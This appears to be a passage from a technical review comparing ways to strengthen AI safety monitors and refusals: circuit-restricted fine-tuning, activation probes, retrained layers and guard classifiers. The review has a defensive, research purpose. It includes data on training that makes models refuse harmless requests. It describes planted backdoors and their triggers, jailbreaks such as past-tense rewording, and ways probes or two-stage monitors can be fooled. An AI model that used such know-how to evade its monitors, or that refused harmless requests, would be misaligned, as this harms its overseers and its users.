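### Few weights or the right weights

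Training only the circuit changes fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning and uses circuit analysis to select them. Comparing both methods with a run that trains the same number of randomly chosen weights separates these two effects.

SafeEvo includes this control for three models and two training methods: supervised fine-tuning on refusals, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a safe and a harmful answer. The table averages the six combinations of model and method. The harmful requests are plain ones from the HarmBench collection, and the harmless ones come from XSTest, whose questions only sound dangerous.

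| Weights trained | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 2.3% |
| All layers, with LoRA | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Random neurons | 15.6% | 4.5% |
| Refusal circuit | 3.9% | 6.7% |

Training random neurons instead of using ordinary LoRA cut false refusals from 16.2% to 4.5%, so this benefit required no knowledge of the circuit. Training fewer weights may not be the only cause, because the LoRA runs also trained the attention layers, which the other two methods left alone. Training the circuit instead of random neurons made the models safer, cutting harmful answers from 15.6% to 3.9%, but slightly raised false refusals.

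When Yu and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds, training the circuit still led to a lower rate of harmful answers than training random neurons, by 7 to 15 percentage points depending on the model. In Llama, the worst circuit run answered 8.8% of the harmful requests, compared with 11.3% for the best of 18 random runs. The exception in the main results was Qwen trained with DPO. Both versions refused every harmful request, but the circuit version also refused 17.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 8.0% for the random version.

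Training only a small set of weights can still badly harm a model. The researchers also tried SN-Tune, an earlier method that trains components that are highly active on every prompt in a harmful set. It selected roughly as many components as the circuit had, though some were in the attention layers. After fine-tuning on the same refusals, Llama answered none of the harmful requests but refused 86% of the harmless ones, and its GSM8K mathematics score fell by 19 points. The score fell by 1.4 points when only the circuit was trained and by 4.6 with ordinary LoRA. SN-Tune's selection method is a poor way to choose a monitor's components because those active on every harmful prompt may also be active on every other prompt.

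### Testing the wrong components

Kasliwal and colleagues tested the choice of components differently. For each of five kinds of harm, they found the MLP components that mattered most for refusal. They then trained two copies of the model, changing only those components. One copy learned to refuse harmful prompts and the other to comply with the same prompts. They added a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

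W′ = W + α(W₊ − W₋)

Subtracting one copy from the other removes the changes they share, such as any adaptation to the style of the prompts. The researchers compared this edit with the same procedure applied to all the weights of that type and, separately, to the lowest-ranked components.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit edit refused on average 20 percentage points more harmful prompts than the edit to the lowest-ranked components. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as confirmation that their search found the right ones. But the lowest-ranked edit also refused fewer harmless prompts. Calculating d′ from both rates and averaging over the five kinds of harm leaves only small differences:

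| Weights edited | d′ for Llama-3.1-8B | d′ for Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of the same type | 1.98 | 2.21 |
| Lowest-ranked components | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Circuit | 2.13 | 2.32 |

The edit to the lowest-ranked components seems to have fallen short of the circuit edit more in strength than in accuracy. It used the α chosen for the circuit, and a larger value might have closed much of the gap. The comparison with unrestricted editing is also uncertain, because the researchers chose α for the circuit under a cap on refusals of harmless requests but matched the methods on refusals of harmful ones. Every result comes from a single run.

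Restricting the edit to the circuit helped most with requests about crime. Llama refused 86.0% of these requests and 15.4% of harmless prompts after the unrestricted edit, compared with 83.6% and 2.6% after the circuit edit. The circuit edit had no advantage in either model for legal advice or sexual content.

The edits were also less selective than the paper's title suggests. Editing a Llama model to refuse hateful requests also raised its refusal rate on a small set of health requests from 50% to 80%. The circuits for different kinds of harm shared many components, with an average Jaccard index of 0.57, so editing one partly edits the others. This overlap helped against unfamiliar jailbreaks, where Llama's refusal rate rose from 32% to between 53% and 92%. General knowledge hardly changed, but scores for following instructions, which a guard model also has to do, fell by up to 8.5 points.

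### When the mask made no difference

For mathematics, Prakash and colleagues ran the same training with and without restricting it to the circuit. They used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many versions of each problem that differ in details such as names and numbers.

| Model | Before | Circuit only | All components, same data | LoRA, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
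| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

In the paper's headline result, Gemma-2-2B gained 11.4 points from training that updated only 1.59% of its components. The same training without that restriction gained 12.1 points, and LoRA gained 16.8. Across the four models, the average gain was 7.2 points with the restriction and 7.5 without it.

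The choice of training examples mattered more. Prakash and colleagues built each example by comparing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. When they changed only the circuit, training on the first word where the two solutions differed raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, while training on the word that tipped the model towards a wrong answer raised it by 7.2.

The restriction also didn't prevent much damage, because unrestricted training did little. With the better examples, unrestricted training lowered no general benchmark by more than 0.6 points. With the weaker examples, the restriction had one clear benefit. Unrestricted training lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on a trivia test by 4.0 points, while restricted training lowered it by only 0.4.

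The comparison with LoRA is harder to interpret because the LoRA runs used more problems, but without the carefully chosen words, and their results depended heavily on the learning rate. The best rate raised Gemma-2-9B to 85.0%, while the next higher rate in the experiment lowered it to 66.8%. Someone who tried only the higher rate would have concluded that circuit-restricted training was far better.

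These tests also involve little distribution shift. Each model trained on problems from the templates on which it scored below 80%, which made up 26 to 78 of the benchmark's 100 templates, depending on the model. The test problems were new versions of all 100, so the only templates missing from training were ones the model already handled well. The equivalent for a monitor would be to tune it on the jailbreak templates it often misses, then test it on both those templates and the ones it already catches, with different requests inserted.

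### Removing a backdoor and preserving refusals

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that a trigger sets off. *SafeSeek* planted one that made models refuse any request beginning with a nonsense phrase. The researchers used on/off switches to find the backdoor's circuit, then fine-tuned only that circuit on clean examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Ordinary LoRA also reduced it to zero and scored almost the same on GSM8K (68.8%, against 68.4% for circuit-only training). The paper says that about 1% of parameters were trained, but its detailed results imply 2.0% for Llama and 5.8% for Qwen3-8B.

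Training may not have been necessary. Switching off 0.42% of Llama's neurons reduced the trigger's success rate to zero on familiar inputs and 0.4% on unfamiliar ones, and the model scored 72.0% on GSM8K. A planted backdoor is also unusually easy to isolate, because the attacker recently added it to a model that worked without it. A guard model's ability to recognise harm developed alongside its other abilities, so the circuit for it is probably harder to isolate.

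The second experiment addressed a common side effect of fine-tuning, in which training a chat model to be more helpful weakens its refusals. Llama gave harmless responses to 95.0% of harmful requests before this training, 89.3% after training with LoRA, and 94.0% after training with the restricted method.

It is unclear whether the restricted method trained only the safety circuit, as the main text describes, or left that circuit out of the training, as the abstract describes. In either case, there was no control using randomly chosen weights, which could have shown whether the circuit mattered. The researchers report usefulness as a mathematics score, which was about the same for both methods but doesn't show how much helpfulness each model learned. A model that had learned very little would also have kept its refusals.

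### ASGuard and how far a narrow fix reaches

Scaling the past-tense heads, as described earlier, is only part of Park and colleagues' method, ASGuard. They first compare the circuits for two groups of requests, those the model refuses in the present tense but answers in the past tense and those it refuses in both. They target the heads that appear only in the first group's circuits and learn scaling factors that weaken the attack's route through them. They then fine-tune the whole model on refusals with the scaling in place, and remove the scaling afterward. This is meant to make the model learn another way to refuse while the vulnerable heads are rescaled.

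ASGuard lets every weight change, so it is not strictly circuit-restricted training. It is still a good test of whether circuit analysis can repair one known weakness without affecting much else. The table gives d′, calculated as before from attack success and refusals of harmless prompts.

| Model | Past-tense attacks that succeed | Difficult harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 29% → 67% | 0.76 → 0.97 |
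| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 13% → 71% | 1.11 → 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 71% → 88% | −0.23 → −0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 44% → 69% | 0.75 → 0.84 |

The attack became much less successful in all four models, but false refusals also rose sharply in all four. The d′ values show no general improvement in telling attacks from harmless prompts, though these values are rough because the researchers reworded each harmful request twenty times and the harmless prompts are of a different kind. General knowledge was unaffected. In Gemma, scaling alone had cut the MMLU score from 72.2% to 50.3%, but the fine-tuning step restored it.

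In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning came close to matching ASGuard. When past-tense refusals made up 5% of the training data, 21% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 51% of the harmless prompts. When refusals made up 30%, 3% of attacks succeeded and it refused 80% of the harmless prompts. ASGuard's results lie between these, so a mixture with perhaps 15% refusals might have done about as well. ASGuard had a clearer advantage in OLMo, which refused 69% of the harmless prompts, compared with 92% after ordinary fine-tuning that gave similar protection. The researchers adjusted ASGuard's settings for each model but used the same learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning in every model.

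They also ran the full procedure on ten random heads in Llama. Only 5% of attacks succeeded, but the model refused 89% of the harmless prompts, which lowered d′ to 0.42. The circuit heads did clearly better on d′, although the random heads had done slightly better in the scaling step alone. The result depends on one random set and on settings chosen for the circuit heads.

It is hard to judge how far the repair generalises, because the researchers found the heads, trained the scaling factors and measured success on rewordings of the same 100 requests, and they describe no held-out set. They did test the repaired Llama model on two attacks not used in its training. The success rate of GCG fell from 15% to 1%, and the success rate of LogiBreak, which rewrites a request in formal logic, fell from 30% to 15%. Versions of ASGuard built specifically against these attacks lowered the rates to 1%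 and 13%, so the past-tense repair protected almost as well.

This result could reflect either broad generalisation or a general tendency to refuse, since a model that refuses two-thirds of difficult harmless prompts will probably refuse many unfamiliar attacks too. Testing the model on harmless questions written in formal logic would help to separate the two explanations. Someone who repaired a guard model in this way would likewise need to test it on harmless questions in the past tense, such as how medieval armies made gunpowder.

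The repair also made the original circuit analysis out of date. When Park and colleagues searched Llama again after the training, ten of the eleven vulnerable heads no longer appeared in the attack's circuit. The new list of vulnerable heads contained the remaining one and two others. The first comparison had excluded those two because they appeared in the circuits for both groups of requests.

### Refusing more or detecting better

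XSTest is a harder test of discrimination because it also contains 200 harmful requests worded to resemble the harmless ones. SafeEvo reports results for both sets, which is enough to estimate d′ for each model. An answer counts as a detection if Llama Guard does not judge it unsafe.

| Model | Before training | LoRA, supervised | Circuit, supervised | LoRA, DPO | Circuit, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
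| Llama-3-8B | 2.04 | 0.87 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.33 | 1.08 | 1.55 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 2.29 | 2.38 |

Training the circuit lowered the estimate in four of six cases and raised it in two. Llama and Mistral each refused only two of the 250 harmless requests before training, so their starting values are uncertain. But there is no sign of consistent improvement, even though the same models refused far more of the plain harmful requests. After supervised training, the circuit version of Llama still answered 62% of the lookalike harmful requests, compared with 64.5% before. Ordinary LoRA reduced this to 50.5% but caused many more false refusals.

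The way SafeEvo finds its circuit may explain this. The search uses only harmful requests and looks for neurons that can produce a refusal. It doesn't require those neurons to be inactive on harmless text, so it may select the part of the model that produces refusals and miss the part that recognises harm. Kasliwal and colleagues' search has the same limitation, because it compares a refusal with a compliant reply to the same harmful prompt. A search in a guard model would also need harmless texts, so that the chosen components have to distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

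Only one result in these studies involves classifying text, and it comes from another backdoor in SafeSeek. The models had to name the topic of a news article, and the attacker had trained them to give the wrong topic when the article was rewritten as poetry. Switching off 0.14% of Llama's neurons reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 15% on articles from the same source and to 30% on articles from another. An attacker who could tamper with a guard model's training data might plant a similar rule, and this method might remove it. But the method suppresses a circuit instead of training one, and SafeSeek did not compare it with fine-tuning on this task.

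## Probes and retrained layers as the ordinary ways to improve a monitor

To improve a monitor, a developer would normally train a probe, retrain the last layer of an existing model or fine-tune a separate classifier. These are strong baselines that a circuit edit has to beat. A probe takes almost no compute to run and can match a much larger classifier, although its accuracy often falls on data unlike its training data. Choosing interpretable components as the probe's inputs has seldom improved it.

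### Anthropic's comparison of cheap monitors

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about making biological weapons, and half were harmless. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not appear in the training data. They also included another 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

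The simplest monitor was a linear probe on the average activation over all tokens. It did badly on long prompts, where a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. A second version scores each token separately and keeps a moving average:

average at token t = 0.5 × score at token t + 0.5 × average at token t − 1

The highest value of the moving average becomes the score for the whole prompt. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the moving average peaks at 0.69, and harmless text after them doesn't lower that peak. For a third probe, a question about biological harm is added to the end of the prompt, and the probe uses the activations at the question's last token.

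The researchers also retrained a copy of the main model's final layer, which reuses the earlier layers' computation. The table compares these monitors with separate classifiers of different sizes. The compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the main model's size confidential.

| Monitor | Extra compute, as a share of the main model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
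| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a classifier costing 25% |

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. On data like the training set, the partly retrained models made worse predictions than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the large model's existing representations helped the partly retrained models generalise. Retraining a small part of a network can therefore make it generalise well, even when nobody has searched for a circuit.

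A monitor that uses little compute can also screen prompts for one that uses more. The total compute is then that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the moving-average probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the system uses about 5.1% as much compute as running the largest classifier on every prompt. In the experiments, using this probe or the single retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy.

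However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse against attackers who target them directly, partly because they are built into the model under attack. A two-stage system is also vulnerable because a prompt that fools the first stage never reaches the second.

### Later results from Anthropic and Google

In a follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system against people trying to defeat it. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. It would have refused 0.05% of requests and used about one-fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions,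 and none that worked on all eight. This is good evidence for the combined system, but it does not show how well the probe alone would resist attack.

Averaging the probe's score with a small classifier's worked better than averaging two classifiers' scores, because the probe and the classifier shared fewer errors than the two classifiers did. In the two-part model, adding a signal with independent errors also increases the separation between harmful and harmless text, whereas amplifying a signal the monitor already uses only changes that signal's weight.

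At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so they changed how the probe combines tokens. One of their designs takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. Good results on other kinds of new input also required varied training data. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than either alone, but none of the techniques helped much against attackers who adapt.

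### A probe already chooses its weights

In a linear probe's score, w·h + b, the activation h is the sum of what the model's components have written into the residual stream. Suppose one head writes an amount c along a direction u, which has length one. The head then contributes c(w·u) to the score. If c is 2 and w·u is 0.5, the contribution is 1, and doubling the head's output raises it to 2. The developer could get the same result by changing the probe's weights to

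w′ = w + (w·u)u

This doubles the weight along u and leaves the weights along all directions at right angles to u unchanged. Training adjusts the weights along all directions together to find the combination that best fits the labelled examples. Scaling a component by hand replaces one of these learned weights with a guess.

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to calculate a probe's weights, makes the connection with the two-part model explicit:

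w ∝ S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

Here μ is the average activation for each class, and S is the within-class covariance matrix. For two parts, the formula gives the best scale derived earlier, whether or not their errors are correlated.

Scaling a component can still do things that retraining a probe cannot. If two heads write along the same direction, a probe on the residual stream cannot separate their contributions, but scaling can strengthen only the more reliable head. Scaling a component several layers before the probe also changes what the layers in between compute. If a developer expects a shift that the training data does not reflect, such as more politely worded attacks, they could add some polite attacks to the data and retrain the probe instead of scaling a component.

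### Do interpretable components help detection?

Researchers have also tested probes trained on SAE features instead of raw activations. If a few interpretable features captured harmful intent, a probe that used only those features might ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes for detecting harmful prompts in 2025, using the Gemma 2 9B chat model and about 4,000 training prompts. The test used different datasets, two jailbreaks absent from training, and harmful-looking prompts with innocent purposes, such as a request to repeat a text in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data but did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Training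 the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the classes. The researchers removed such differences before training either kind of probe, which probably improved the linear probe's result as well.

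In a broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five other methods improved classification on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the method that performed best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They selected an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no consistent gain when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets with a shift between training and test data, they often generalised worse than ordinary probes.

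Sam Marks, who worked on SHIFT, objected to this way of testing interpretability. He argued that even perfect features would not necessarily make a sparse probe generalise better, and that a fairer test would let people use their understanding to choose which features to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar by having a language model rank eight features by relevance. On two of three tasks, keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, the probe needed all eight.

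In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that SAE features improved the detection of harassment and violence in GPT-4o's activations when the test data resembled the training data. But the SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests where the language or format changed. Asking the model whether the text contained the forbidden content, then probing the last token, matched or beat the ordinary probe in all four. This method needs extra computation but no knowledge of circuits.

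The clearest success comes from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes its probes for finding personal information in messages to a shopping company's AI agent. Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic English and Japanese text and tested them on real messages, where SAE probes found more than other probes. But a smaller, fine-tuned text classifier found as much as the SAE probes when an exact match was required, and more when a partial match was enough.

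SAE features may also leave out much of the signal that a probe uses. For one published probe, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that 74% of the margin between the classes lay in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce. Removing the features most closely related to the probe barely changed its classifications of the original activations. Amplifying those features might have had just as little effect. These experiments provide evidence about finding useful components, but none of them tested the effect of strengthening those components.

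### How probes perform on unfamiliar datasets

The AUC of 0.999 on harmful intent is not typical. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) repeatedly trained a probe on 17 of 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well in ordinary cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

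SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones on Llama, with an AUC of 0.838, but better on Gemma-3-27B, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%. Fomin also looked for shortcuts among the 50 most heavily weighted SAE features in Llama, counting a feature as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight by more than half. Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Suppressing a few components may therefore not repair a monitor, although this worked for refusal phrases in guard models.

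At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, Fomin's probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and 53% of the attacks hidden in documents or other outside data. Llama Guard caught 29% and 27%, at a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect, and the probe caught 65%. The two monitors had different training data, so these figures do not show that probing is a better method than fine-tuning.

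The size of the monitored model may matter too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data, but their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a new dataset. The best score on the new dataset was 0.774, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 on it with a 70-billion-parameter model.

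### Following the signal through the layers

Most probes use activations from one layer. HERALD, the detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), uses every layer. It finds a harm direction at each layer with linear discriminant analysis and measures how closely the last token's activation aligns with it. It then summarises these measurements across layers in seven numbers, including the final value, how smoothly the signal rises and the layer at which it first becomes strong. A network with 288 parameters uses these numbers to make the final classification.

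Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight benchmarks against four guard models. Using activations from OLMo2-7B, it beat the best guard on average F1 (89.3 against 87.8) and on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak (98.4 against 96.9). But the best guard did better on ToxicChat (78.9 against 74.6) and on OpenAI's moderation data (81.5 against 73.1).

HERALD's advantage depended on which model supplied the activations. With Llama, Mistral or Qwen, it scored lower than the best guard both on average and on WildJailbreak, although the paper's text describes a win on WildJailbreak for every model. The paper identifies the guards only as A to D and does not describe their training, so differences in training data could explain the results in either direction. One of the eight benchmarks comes from the same collection as HERALD's training data.

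The OLMo2 version did nearly as well using only the final layer's value, averaging 87.8, the same as the best guard. It still scored 79.9 with random directions in place of the learned ones, so much of the performance did not depend on finding a harm direction. HERALD also needed little data. Its F1 on WildGuardMix was 83.7 with 100 training examples, compared with 87.9 with the full training set. This reduces the advantage that a circuit edit gains over probes by needing only a few dozen examples.

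### Comparing the routes

A probe's score never enters the residual stream, so running the probe doesn't change the monitored model's response unless the operator acts on a flag. A retrained layer has the same advantage if it is a separate copy whose output goes only to the monitor. But amplifying a head inside the monitored model changes the input to every later layer, even for harmless messages.

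*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa et al., 2026) uses this separation to restore safety in chat models after fine-tuning has weakened it. A small network beside the frozen model takes the model's activations as input and sends harmful prompts to a refusal. This cut the rate of harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, while accuracy on the models' ordinary tasks stayed within 1% of its original level on average.

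A probe still depends on the model whose activations it uses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC on later versions of a model. But a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Developers therefore need to check the false-alarm rate on their own data.

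| Route | Labelled data in the main studies | Compute for each message | Access to weights | Effect on the monitored model | Evidence under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | About 4,000 to 100,000 examples | Almost none | None, but needs the activations | None | Many tests, with results from near perfect to poor |
| One retrained layer | About 70,000 examples | About 4% of the main model's | A copy of the final layer | None, if kept separate | Good results on unfamiliar jailbreaks in one study |
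| Separate fine-tuned classifier | About 70,000 examples | 0.6% to 100% of the main model's | Only the classifier's own | None | Unfamiliar jailbreaks and human attackers |
| Amplified circuit | 51 pairs of prompts, plus attacks for choosing the factor | No extra | Must change the weights or outputs of the network containing the circuit | Changes a chatbot's answers, but not if the circuit is in a separate guard | Tests on chatbots and an image classifier, none on a dedicated monitor |
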